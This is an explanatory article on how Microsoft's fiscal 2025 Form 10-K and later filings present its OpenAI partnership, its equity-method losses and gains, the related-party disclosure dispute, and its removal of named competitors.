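# Microsoft's fiscal 2025 annual report on OpenAI and AI risks

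## What is a Form 10-K, and what was Microsoft's deal with OpenAI in July 2025?

Form 10-K is the annual report that a US public company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The company uses it to describe its business and risks, explain its results and present audited accounts. On 30 July 2025, Microsoft filed its 10-K for fiscal 2025, which ran from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. By then Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It also supplied OpenAI with computing power and built its own products on OpenAI's models.

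Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2025) reports revenue of $281.7 billion for the year, 15 percent more than in fiscal 2024. Operating income, the profit from running the business before investment results, interest and tax, was $128.5 billion, and net income was $101.8 billion. Disclosure rules depend largely on what is material to investors, and $1 billion is about 1 percent of Microsoft's net income for the year. Microsoft may therefore cover in one paragraph a deal that a smaller company would describe over several pages.

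Microsoft filed its fiscal 2023 report on 27 July 2023 and its fiscal 2024 report on 30 July 2024. The officers' certifications in the fiscal 2026 report are dated 29 July 2026. Much of the wording stays the same from year to year, so a change is often more informative than the text itself.

### What each part of the report does

Four parts of the 10-K are relevant to OpenAI and AI. In Item 1, "Business", Microsoft describes its products, organization and markets, and discusses the competition in each of its three segments. Item 1A contains the risk factors. In Item 7, Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), management explains the results in prose. Microsoft described the MD&A in its fiscal 2024 report as a supplement to the financial statements, to be read alongside them. Item 8 contains those statements and notes on the accounting behind the figures.

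The outside auditor gives an opinion on only one of these four, Item 8. At a company of Microsoft's size, the auditor also reports separately on internal control over financial reporting, the checks meant to keep the accounts accurate. Auditing standards require the auditor to read the rest of the report for material conflicts with the accounts, a much more limited task than an audit. The auditor's opinion therefore covers a loss recorded in the notes but not a statement about OpenAI in Item 1 or the MD&A.

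Management is responsible for the whole report. Chief executive Satya Nadella and chief financial officer Amy Hood each stated, in certifications attached to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), that to their knowledge the report fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. They also took responsibility for the procedures that bring material information to their attention.

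When Microsoft filed its fiscal 2025 report, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the narrative parts of filings, required the risk factors section to discuss the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky. Each risk needed a descriptive heading and a concise explanation of how it affects the company, but companies did not have to estimate its probability. The rule discouraged companies from listing risks that could apply to any business and required them to put any they did list at the end of the section. Microsoft's fiscal 2024 report has such a group, headed "General Risks".

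A listed risk is therefore something that could happen, not a forecast that it will. In the fiscal 2024 report, Microsoft warns that a major earthquake could disrupt its operations, because its headquarters and much of its research are in a seismically active region. This warning is neither a prediction of an earthquake nor an admission that the buildings are unsound. The warnings about AI also use "may" and "could", and they have the same legal status.

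Companies also have a legal reason to list many risks. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Microsoft cites at the front of each report, shields many forward-looking statements from private lawsuits if meaningful cautionary language accompanies them. A risk's inclusion is therefore weak evidence that management worries about it. But this protection has limits. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim over risk disclosures that described a problem as merely possible after it had already happened.

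### The partnership up to mid-2025

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion in 2021, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). On 23 January 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a "third phase", a multiyear investment that it described only as multibillion-dollar; its total funding commitment later stood at $13 billion. Microsoft promised more specialized supercomputers for OpenAI's research. The agreement also let each company commercialize the resulting technology independently, so the two could become rivals. OpenAI (2023) stressed that it remained a "capped-profit" company, one that limits what investors can earn, and that a nonprofit still governed it.

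For the next two years Microsoft described Azure, its cloud-computing service, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That changed on 21 January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced new terms alongside the launch of Stargate, a project to build large-scale computing infrastructure for OpenAI. Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal. It also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training models, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services. The other main terms were to last until the contract ended in 2030. These were Microsoft's access to OpenAI's intellectual property, revenue sharing, and exclusivity on OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models.

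### The terms in the fiscal 2025 report

Six months later, Microsoft included a much shorter version of these terms in a five-sentence paragraph of the MD&A, under "Industry Trends and Opportunities". It first calls the relationship a long-term strategic partnership dating from 2019, then states five terms.

Microsoft is a "major investor" in OpenAI. The paragraph gives neither the size of the stake nor the sum invested.

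The two companies have "reciprocal revenue-sharing arrangements", so each pays the other. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI products on its cloud, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) later explained. OpenAI paid Microsoft a percentage of its own revenue. The 10-K paragraph gives no percentages or amounts, so it does not show which company was the net payer.

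Microsoft has the right to integrate OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, into its products. This right allowed it to build Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models.

Azure was the only cloud allowed to host OpenAI's API, so Amazon and Google could not offer the same access on their clouds. Microsoft offered access under the name Azure OpenAI Service. A business that wanted to put an OpenAI model into its own software could buy access from OpenAI or Microsoft, but the model ran in Microsoft's data centers either way.

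Finally, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity needs. When OpenAI wanted more computing power, Microsoft had the first chance to supply it, and OpenAI could turn to another provider if Microsoft declined. This was much weaker than exclusivity. Microsoft could choose which of OpenAI's demands to meet, and OpenAI's growth no longer had to wait for Microsoft to build more capacity.

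The passage on OpenAI is quite different in the earlier reports. In Microsoft's *Annual Report* (2023), it is four sentences in Item 1: the two companies have a long-term partnership; Microsoft deploys OpenAI's models across its consumer and enterprise products; Azure, as exclusive cloud provider, "powers all of OpenAI's workloads"; and Microsoft has increased its investment in supercomputers for OpenAI's research. Microsoft repeated all four sentences in the fiscal 2024 report. Neither passage mentions an ownership interest, revenue sharing or intellectual property rights.

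In its fiscal 2025 report, Microsoft moved its account of OpenAI from the description of its business to management's discussion of its industry, and replaced a product description with something closer to a summary of a contract. After January 2025, Microsoft had to drop its claim to power all of OpenAI's workloads. The new paragraph is more useful to an investor because it lists the ways Microsoft gains or loses from OpenAI's fortunes.

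The July paragraph still left out two important conditions. One was the 2030 end date, which Microsoft had published in January. The other concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, which the contract defined in its own way. Microsoft's October 2025 announcement of the next agreement implies that Microsoft's rights had not previously covered models developed after AGI. Someone who read only the July paragraph would not have known that a technical milestone could cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest models.

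### What changed after the filing

The terms in the fiscal 2025 report remained current for three months. Microsoft announced a new definitive agreement with OpenAI on 28 October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and an amendment to it on 27 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI also announced both (OpenAI, 2025, 2026).

| Term | July 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | "Major investor", no size given | Roughly 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion | "Major shareholder" |
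| Revenue sharing | In both directions | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a total cap |
| Rights to models and products | For use in Microsoft's products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| API | Exclusive to Azure | Exclusive to Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud |
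| New computing capacity | Right of first refusal | Right ended; OpenAI to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | No change announced |

Alongside the October agreement, OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to profit). Microsoft's 27 percent stake is its share of all holdings in the company, including those of employees, other investors and the OpenAI Foundation. The stake was 32.5 percent before OpenAI's recent funding rounds diluted it. Microsoft recorded a net accounting gain on the investment in fiscal 2026, after a loss the year before.

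Microsoft gave up the first chance to supply OpenAI's future capacity needs and gained a purchase commitment from OpenAI equal to almost nine-tenths of Microsoft's fiscal 2025 revenue. The announcement includes no timetable for the spending.

Most of the other October terms concern AGI. Before then, OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, but now an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now extended past AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above the scale of the leading systems of the day.

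OpenAI also gained the right to develop some products jointly with third parties and to run the non-API ones on any cloud. It could release open-weight models, which others can download and run themselves, if the models met certain capability criteria. Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Microsoft sent the October announcement to the SEC as an exhibit to its *Form 8-K* (2025), the form companies use to report events between regular filings. Microsoft "furnished" the announcement rather than "filed" it, so one of the liability provisions of the Securities Exchange Act doesn't cover the text, though the general ban on fraud still applies. The announcement is the company's summary of its own contract and carries somewhat less legal weight than the same words would in a 10-K.

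The arrangement came under strain within months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, and the two companies issued a joint statement that their October terms were unchanged. In that statement, Microsoft (2026) described Azure's exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Neither the fiscal 2025 paragraph nor the October announcement includes that qualifier. It suggests that the exclusive right was narrower than "the OpenAI API is exclusive to Azure" implied, or at least that the companies now found it convenient to read it narrowly.

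The April amendment ended the exclusivity two months later, allowing OpenAI to serve all its products to customers through any cloud provider. Azure remains its primary cloud, and new products appear there first unless Microsoft cannot support the capabilities they need and chooses not to. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, which Bloomberg Law presented as what OpenAI gave up in exchange for its release from exclusivity. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a finding that AGI had arrived would no longer end them. Microsoft accepted a cap on the total payments in exchange for that certainty.

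The fiscal 2026 report has a shorter version of the OpenAI paragraph. Microsoft writes that it "extended this partnership" in October 2025 and April 2026, that it remains a major investor with rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and that it will continue to receive revenue-sharing payments. Microsoft removed the word "reciprocal" and the sentences on the API and the right of first refusal. "Extended" is accurate for the license, which now runs two years longer than it did in July 2025, but it is a favorable way to describe an amendment that ended Microsoft's exclusive rights. An investor would have to compare the two years' paragraphs, or read the April announcement, to notice what was missing.

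## How does Microsoft account for its stake in OpenAI?

Microsoft explains its accounting for OpenAI in a few sentences of the audited notes to its financial statements. The method is in Note 1, the effect on profit is in Note 3, and Note 4 has the balance-sheet total for a group of investments that includes OpenAI.

### Why Microsoft does not consolidate OpenAI

A company that controls another must consolidate it, which means adding the other company's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own. Control usually comes from holding a majority of votes. But votes don't reliably show who has control when contracts divide up power and profit, as they did at OpenAI, so US accounting rules have a separate test for a variable interest entity (VIE).

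Microsoft sets out the test in Note 1. An investor is the "primary beneficiary" of a VIE, and must consolidate it, if it meets both of these conditions:

- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance.
- It has an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE.

Microsoft concluded that it is not the primary beneficiary of any variable interest entity (VIE) in which it invests, but it gives no reasons for individual companies. Microsoft could hardly deny a significant exposure to OpenAI's losses after committing $13 billion, so the conclusion probably rests on its lack of power over OpenAI, which a nonprofit governed. Microsoft had never treated itself as OpenAI's controlling investor in its accounts, although Om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) describes it as "no longer the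 controlling investor" after OpenAI's restructuring.

If Microsoft had concluded that it must consolidate OpenAI, it would have had to include all of OpenAI's costs in its own operating results and then allocate part of the loss to OpenAI's other owners. It also could not have counted its sales of cloud services to OpenAI as revenue, because a consolidated group cannot count sales to itself.

Microsoft uses the equity method for its investment in OpenAI Global, LLC, which was then OpenAI's for-profit company. In its July 2025 annual report, Microsoft disclosed "total funding commitments of $13 billion" but not how much of that it had paid. In its quarterly report of 30 October 2025, it disclosed that it had paid $11.6 billion by the end of September. The accounting newsletter Deep Quarry noted that this was the first time Microsoft had reported the amount paid separately from the amount committed.

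### How the equity method works

The equity method is for an investor that has significant influence over a company but does not control it. The rules generally presume such influence at 20 to 50 percent of the votes. The investor first records what it paid, then updates the carrying value each period:

closing carrying value = opening carrying value + new investment + share of profit (or − share of loss) − distributions received

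A loss at OpenAI therefore reduces Microsoft's profit for the period and the carrying value of its investment by the same amount.

Under the equity method, a rise in OpenAI's market valuation does not by itself allow Microsoft to increase the carrying value of its stake. If an employee sells OpenAI shares to an outside fund at a record price, OpenAI has earned nothing, so Microsoft has no profit to record. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its stake at $135 billion, more than 22 times the carrying value of all its equity-method investments combined four months earlier. Microsoft must, however, write an investment down if its fair value falls below its carrying value and the decline looks lasting.

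Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's OpenAI losses hidden as part of $4.7 billion 'other' expense* explains that an investor normally stops recording losses once they have reduced the carrying value of its stake to zero, unless it commits more money. Under US rules, an existing promise of further support also counts, so Microsoft could have kept recording losses for somewhat longer because part of the $13 billion was still unpaid.

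The one exception to the rule about valuations is when OpenAI itself sells new shares at a high price. The money it receives can raise the book value of Microsoft's stake, which had a very large effect in fiscal 2026.

### The losses in "Other, net"

Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's results in a line of Note 3 called "Other, net". The line shows losses of $223 million in fiscal 2023, $1,319 million in fiscal 2024 and $4,725 million in fiscal 2025. In the 2025 report, Microsoft says the line "primarily reflects net recognized losses on equity method investments, including OpenAI".

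"Other, net" is part of non-operating income and expense, so a loss there does not reduce operating income. In fiscal 2025, Microsoft subtracted $4.9 billion of net non-operating expense, nearly all of it from "Other, net", to reach pre-tax income of $123.6 billion. The "Other, net" loss equaled about 3.8 percent of pre-tax income.

This placement is correct under the equity method, but an investor who looks only at operating income sees the benefit of having OpenAI as a customer and misses the losses from owning part of it. When OpenAI buys computing power from Azure, the sale raises Microsoft's revenue and usually its operating income. The same purchase is a cost to OpenAI and adds to its losses, and Microsoft reports its share of those losses below operating income.

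Readers in 2025 could not tell how much of the line came from OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) gave the separate figures in its fiscal 2026 report.

| Fiscal year | Other, net | OpenAI's effect before tax, disclosed in July 2026 | All equity-method investments at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −$223 million | No figure | No figure |
| 2024 | −$1,319 million | −$1.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| 2025 | −$4,725 million | −$4.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
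| 2026 | +$4,722 million | +$6.5 billion | $12.0 billion |

In fiscal 2024 and 2025, the OpenAI losses were slightly larger than the whole Other, net line, so "primarily" was an understatement. The remaining items must have come to a small net gain, unless Microsoft recorded part of the OpenAI loss elsewhere. Treating Other, net as the OpenAI loss would have produced an error of only about $0.1 billion in fiscal 2025, but $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026.

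### Did Microsoft name OpenAI?

Microsoft names OpenAI in Note 3, directly below the table that contains the $4,725 million, and again in Note 1. Some press coverage in October 2025 wrongly reported otherwise. Tom's Hardware wrote that the filing "never mentions the company by name" in connection with these losses, and Windows Central's *Microsoft is reportedly being less than truthful about its OpenAI dealings* reported that Microsoft didn't mention OpenAI when discussing the item.

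The claim would have been right about the same passages a year earlier. In the fiscal 2024 report, Microsoft described the same two-part VIE test and reached the same conclusion, but did not mention OpenAI in its policy on investments. Its explanation of Other, net ended with "equity method investments". Microsoft also gave no total for those investments, and did not supply the June 2024 figure until the fiscal 2025 report. It improved the fiscal 2025 notes by adding OpenAI's name, the funding commitment and the $6.0 billion total.

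### Why the total stayed at $6.0 billion

Microsoft reported $6.0 billion of equity-method investments in June 2024 and the same amount in June 2025. In between, it recorded about $4.7 billion of losses on them. The carrying-value formula gives a rough figure for what else must have happened:

$6.0 billion − $4.7 billion + additions = $6.0 billion

So additions were about $4.7 billion. This is an inference, because Microsoft published no such figure, and it depends on several assumptions:

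- Nearly all of Other, net was equity-method losses. The later $4.8 billion figure for OpenAI supports this.
- Microsoft subtracted the losses from the carrying value, and did not record some of them as a liability for money it still owed OpenAI.
- No large sale, distribution or change of accounting method altered the total. Microsoft also wrote down equity investments by $951 million during the year, and if some of those were equity-method holdings, the additions were larger.

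Microsoft could have put the new money into several companies. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since Microsoft was still paying off its commitment.

The balance was probably low because Microsoft was paying money in about as fast as OpenAI's losses were using it up. This explanation is simpler and fits the figures better than the two offered by Tom's Hardware, which were that the losses had wiped out the carrying value or that much of the promised money did not yet count as invested capital.

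### The related-party dispute

The more serious criticism is about related parties, which are people or companies close enough to a business that the two may not deal with each other as strangers would. Topic 850 of the US accounting rulebook treats a company as a related party of any investor that holds an equity-method stake in it. The investor must disclose material transactions between them, including the amounts and any balances owed.

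The related-party note in Microsoft's fiscal 2025 report covers only Inflection AI and does not mention OpenAI, a far bigger business partner. Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology in March 2024. Reid Hoffman, a member of Microsoft's board, co-founded Inflection, and two investors connected with him each held less than 10 percent of it. Microsoft says Hoffman took no part in the board's review of the deal. The fiscal 2024 report included the same note.

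Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal* pointed out the inconsistency in late 2025. According to *WSJ: Microsoft is Still Not Meeting Its Financial Disclosure Requirements*, an article on the technology news site Thurrott, Weil argued that Microsoft had made OpenAI a related party "by definition" when it chose the equity method. He said Microsoft had not disclosed a clear figure for the OpenAI losses, the carrying value of the stake, the effect of the revenue-sharing deals or, until that October, its percentage ownership. Microsoft's fiscal 2024 report included that year's $1.3 billion loss without attaching OpenAI's name to it, although Thurrott says the company did not disclose the loss at the time.

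Microsoft's chief communications officer, Frank Shaw, replied that the company's financial statements "comply fully with generally accepted accounting principles" and that an independent firm audits them. An audit is evidence that an accounting choice was defensible, but in the quoted reply Shaw did not explain why OpenAI was absent from the related-party note.

The best available defense is materiality, since companies need not apply the related-party rule to immaterial items. An item is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Accountants often start from a threshold of 5 percent of pre-tax income, and Microsoft's fiscal 2025 loss from OpenAI was below that. Since 1999, however, SEC staff guidance has warned companies not to rely on a percentage alone. The size of the loss also doesn't show whether the related-party transactions were material, because the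 loss was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's results, while the rule covers transactions between the two companies, mainly OpenAI's purchases of cloud services and the revenue-sharing payments.

Microsoft first gave figures for its transactions with OpenAI in its fiscal 2026 report, in July 2026. It states there that OpenAI, "as an equity method investee", is a related party under Topic 850. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the year, including revenue-sharing payments, or about 7 percent of its total revenue. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, about three months of that revenue.

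Weil was therefore right about the classification. Microsoft also used the equity method for OpenAI in fiscal 2025, so the reason it gave in 2026 applied then too. It is harder to say whether the omission broke the rules, because Microsoft gave no comparable revenue figure for fiscal 2025 and did not describe the new disclosure as a correction. But even a quarter of the 2026 amount would have been about $6 billion, more than the loss Microsoft did report, and a sum of that size would very likely have been important to investors.

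The timing is also unexplained. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the March quarter, only three months earlier, did not call OpenAI a related party in its investment paragraph. The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* reports that the accounting researcher Olga Usvyatsky suggested the change may be connected with OpenAI's plans to list its shares. This is plausible, since a company going public has to describe its dealings with major shareholders, so the figures might soon have come out anyway. The article also cites a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI provides more than half of Microsoft's AI sales, probably around 70 percent.

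### From losses to a gain

Microsoft began reporting OpenAI's effect on its profit separately on 29 October 2025, with its results for the September quarter. OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3,086 million that quarter, compared with $523 million a year earlier. Excluding this effect made net income growth look better, at 22 percent instead of 12 percent. Microsoft said the adjusted figures would help investors understand its operating performance.

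Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* estimated OpenAI's loss, apparently by dividing Microsoft's new $3.1 billion figure by its 27 percent stake. This calculation is flawed because the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure (Weil put the pre-tax loss at $4.1 billion) and because Microsoft does not simply multiply OpenAI's loss by its ownership percentage.

Microsoft uses hypothetical liquidation at book value, which it described in the March 2026 10-Q. Each period, it calculates how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at their book value, and records the change as income or loss. It uses this method because its rights in a liquidation differ from its percentage ownership. Suppose a company has net assets of $100 million, and in a liquidation other investors would take the first $60 million and one last investor the remaining $40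 million. If the company loses $20 million, the last investor's claim falls to $20 million, so that investor records the entire loss, whether it owns 10 percent of the shares or 50. If Microsoft was already using this method in September 2025, OpenAI's loss could have been well above or below $11.5 billion.

The loss left little of the investment on Microsoft's books. Microsoft had paid in $11.6 billion by the end of September 2025. Subtracting the losses for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and Weil's $4.1 billion figure leaves about $1.2 billion, without accounting for any smaller losses from earlier years. This is another rough inference, but it is consistent with the balance sheet, where the line that includes the OpenAI stake fell from $15.4 billion to $11.5 billion during the quarter. Weil warned that Microsoft might soon have to reduce the stake's book value to zero, after which further losses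 could stop appearing in its results.

OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025 reversed the trend. Microsoft's ownership percentage fell, and it recorded a dilution gain. For example, suppose an investor owns half of a company with net assets of $10 million, so its share is $5 million. A new investor then pays the company $30 million for a quarter of the enlarged business. The first investor now owns 37.5 percent of $40 million, or $15 million. It records a $10 million gain, although it has sold nothing and received no cash.

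Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the December 2025 quarter reports non-operating income of almost $10.0 billion, compared with an expense of $2.3 billion a year earlier. Microsoft attributed $7.6 billion of that quarter's net income to OpenAI. The effect was smaller in later quarters. Microsoft reported that OpenAI reduced net income by $14 million in the March 2026 quarter, and its June results (Microsoft, 2026) imply a gain of about $0.5 billion. In the most recent results, *FY27 Q1* (Microsoft, 28 October 2026), OpenAI added $207 million.

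The quarterly effects add up to a gain of about $5 billion after tax for fiscal 2026. The annual report gives the pre-tax figure, $6.5 billion. Microsoft recorded deferred tax on the dilution gain (Microsoft, 2026). Most of the $6.5 billion came from the recapitalization, so it does not indicate that OpenAI had become profitable.

The adjusted figures now show slower growth than the reported ones. Microsoft's net income for the September 2026 quarter rose 32 percent as reported but 18 percent without OpenAI, because the year-earlier quarter included the $3.1 billion OpenAI loss. The adjustment removes only OpenAI, so adjusted profit for the June 2026 quarter still included a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's investment in Anthropic, the developer of Claude and one of OpenAI's main rivals.

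By June 2026, Microsoft owned about 25 percent of OpenAI and had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion. It still did not report a separate carrying value for the stake, only the $12.0 billion total for all equity-method investments. It also did not divide the $24.1 billion of revenue between cloud services and revenue sharing, or state what it had paid OpenAI before those payments ended. Thurrott's *WSJ Again Sounds the Alarm on Microsoft's Lack of Transparency* reports that in August the *Wall Street Journal* repeated its complaint that investors could not work out the effect of the OpenAI transactions.

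## Does the filing name OpenAI as a competitor?

No, the fiscal 2025 report mentions OpenAI only as a partner or an investment, in the MD&A, the risk factors and the notes to the accounts. Microsoft names no rival companies in the competition sections of Item 1. A year earlier, it named OpenAI there twice, as a competitor in AI offerings and in search and news advertising.

### The wording in the four reports

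| Fiscal year | Rivals to Microsoft's AI offerings | Rivals in search and news advertising |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon CodeWhisperer, Google AI, and "other emerging competitors", including Meta's LLaMA2 | Google, websites, portals, and social platforms "like Meta" |
| 2024 | Amazon, Google, and "other emerging competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta" | Google, OpenAI, websites, portals, and social platforms "like Meta" |
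| 2025 | "Hyperscalers", "other emerging competitors" and open source offerings | Search engines, websites, social platforms and portals |
| 2026 | Same as 2025 | Same as 2025 |

Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon and Google.

In Item 1 of its fiscal 2023 report, Microsoft mentioned OpenAI only as a partner. In fiscal 2024, it repeated its account of the partnership and added OpenAI to both lists of competitors. In both years, it ended the AI list by noting that many of these competitors "are also current or potential partners".

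In its fiscal 2025 report, Microsoft kept the sentence about AI competitors but deleted their names, including OpenAI's. The sentence still refers to "other open source offerings", although the names that preceded "other" are gone. OpenAI fits under "emerging competitors", and the clause about partners still applies to it.

The search paragraph lost more information, because it lists search engines, websites, social platforms and portals as competitors, and ChatGPT is not obviously any of these. In the same part of the report, Microsoft describes its own Copilot as a "digital companion" but lists no AI assistants among the competitors.

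Microsoft also removed the names of other rivals. In its fiscal 2024 report, it named eight competitors to Office, including Apple, Google, Slack and Zoom, and explained what most of them sold. In fiscal 2025, it listed only types of company. It also replaced Nintendo and Sony, the two console makers it had named as Xbox rivals, with "other console platforms". The paragraph on LinkedIn's competition barely changed, because Microsoft had not named LinkedIn's rivals in the two earlier reports.

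The 2025 report added "AI-first application companies" to its list of competitors to Office. It does not define the term, which presumably means companies that build their products around AI instead of adding AI to existing software. OpenAI arguably qualifies, since businesses can use ChatGPT for some of the writing and analysis they would otherwise do in Office. The 2024 report named OpenAI as a rival in cloud AI and search but listed no AI company as a competitor to Office. The 2025 report therefore acknowledges AI competition in one more of Microsoft's main businesses, though it no longer names the competitors.

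### How people read the 2024 listing

Microsoft filed the fiscal 2024 report on 30 July 2024, and its listing of OpenAI as a competitor immediately made news. NBC New York reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, nothing about the relationship had changed and the companies had set up their partnership expecting to compete. That is consistent with the January 2023 agreement, which let each company sell the resulting technology independently.

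The timing encouraged other explanations, because OpenAI had announced a prototype search engine, SearchGPT, five days earlier. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's new SearchGPT takes aim at Google*, presented it as a challenge in AI search. The announcement is a good explanation for the search entry but not for the entry under AI offerings, where OpenAI's model access and ChatGPT were already competing with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and Copilot. Microsoft added Anthropic to the AI list in the same year, which suggests that it was updating the whole list.

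Microsoft was also becoming more of a rival to OpenAI. In March 2024, Nadella hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, to run a new unit called Microsoft AI. The fiscal 2024 report says the unit's work includes "developing advanced AI models".

Some coverage connected the listing with antitrust. *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny* (Bass, 2024) reported that Microsoft had given up its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board earlier in July, amid pressure from regulators. *OpenAI's Biggest Investor Is Now Listed as a Rival* (Shibu, 2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating the partnership in June. APH Networks' *Microsoft now lists OpenAI as a competitor in AI and search*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, suggested that Microsoft might be trying to "change the narrative".

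OpenAI was a competitor by July 2024, which is enough to explain why Microsoft listed it. It is plausible that Microsoft also had regulators in mind, since a company they suspect of being too close to its partner has a reason to stress that the two compete. But the listing would do little to persuade an agency that can demand the contracts, and if it was meant mainly for regulators, it is odd that Microsoft removed the name a year later.

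### What SEC rules require

Companies generally do not have to name their competitors. When Microsoft filed its fiscal 2025 report, Item 101 of Regulation S-K required companies to describe competitive conditions if they were material to understanding the business. A company could meet this requirement by describing its competitors by category.

The rule was more specific before the SEC rewrote it in 2020. Companies generally did not have to name competitors, except where one or a small number of competitors dominated an industry. Under that version, Microsoft would have found it hard to leave Google out of its paragraph on search.

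A general rule still bars a company from omitting a fact if the omission makes the rest of its account misleading. It would be difficult to show that Microsoft did this with OpenAI, because Microsoft says in the fiscal 2025 report that many of its AI competitors are also partners, and it had publicly named OpenAI as a competitor a year before.

According to CNBC's *Microsoft ends tradition of naming competitors in regulatory filings* (2025), Apple, Meta and Nvidia name their rivals in their filings. Amazon has not done so since 1999, Tesla last did in 2020, and Alphabet stopped after 2022. Microsoft had named competitors since at least 1994, and its fiscal 2024 list included more than 25 companies.

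### Why Microsoft dropped the names

Microsoft did not explain the change in the filing, but a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had updated the competition sections to address larger categories, and that the new format reflected how quickly its markets change.

Fast-moving markets are only a partial explanation. A list of names goes out of date, but Microsoft had been revising its list every year and was evidently able to keep it current. Between the 2023 and 2024 reports, for example, it replaced VMware with Broadcom, which had bought VMware, and added the data company Databricks.

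A simpler explanation is that Microsoft was shortening Item 1 as a whole. The section went from 17 pages in fiscal 2024 to 13 in fiscal 2025. Microsoft also cut the descriptions of its engineering groups, including Microsoft AI, and most of its material on corporate social responsibility. The long lists of competitors, with a sentence on what each one sells, were easy to remove, particularly if the rules did not require them.

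General categories may also have helped Microsoft avoid more headlines about a partner turned rival, like those that followed the 2024 listing. In July 2025 the two companies were three months away from a new agreement, and Microsoft may not have wanted to call OpenAI a competitor while they negotiated. There is no direct evidence for that motive, and it would not explain why Microsoft also deleted Nintendo, so at most it could have been one consideration among several.

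Microsoft still talked about its rivals outside the filing. CNBC noted that Nadella referred to Amazon on the earnings call the same day. In May 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI group, had told a conference that Amazon's cloud business still hadn't launched a service using one of Nvidia's newest systems. The change affected what investors could learn from the 10-K, which had let them compare Microsoft's view of its competition from year to year.

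### The warning about strategic alliances

Microsoft does name OpenAI in a risk factor about acquisitions, joint ventures and strategic alliances. The two examples in the fiscal 2025 version are the "third phase" of the OpenAI partnership, announced in January 2023, and Microsoft's purchase of the game publisher Activision Blizzard.

The warnings that follow cover both kinds of deal. A transaction may fail to advance Microsoft's strategy, earn a poor return or distract management. Two other warnings are especially relevant to OpenAI:

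- If an arrangement does not anticipate changes in a party's circumstances and interests, the result may be "early termination or renegotiation".
- Microsoft has "limited ability to control or influence third parties" with whom it has arrangements, so it may not receive the benefits it expects.

Microsoft included the warning about termination and renegotiation in its fiscal 2023 report. It added the warning about limited control in fiscal 2024.

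That was the first annual report after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nadella reportedly had no advance notice, according to NBC New York, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Shibu recounts that Altman planned to lead a new research team at Microsoft but returned to OpenAI within days after pressure from its staff. Microsoft got its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board only after his return.

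The new sentence applies to every partner, and Microsoft does not mention that episode, though the wording readily brings it to mind. The sentence is also consistent with Microsoft's decision not to consolidate OpenAI, which is probably based on the same lack of control.

The fiscal 2025 changes to this risk factor were smaller. Microsoft added digital safety and responsible AI to the policies that an acquired company might fail to meet, but this doesn't cover OpenAI, which Microsoft has not acquired. Microsoft also moved a warning about write-downs of goodwill, the premium a buyer pays above the value of a company's identifiable assets, into the same paragraph. It added nothing about the billions of dollars in losses it was already recording on OpenAI, beyond the general warning of an unsatisfactory return.

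The example was also out of date. By July 2025, the "third phase" was two and a half years old and the companies had renegotiated its terms that January, yet the risk factor still described renegotiation as something that "may" happen. The Alphabet case involved a similar problem, but Microsoft's position was much safer because it had publicly announced the January changes and included its right of first refusal in the MD&A.

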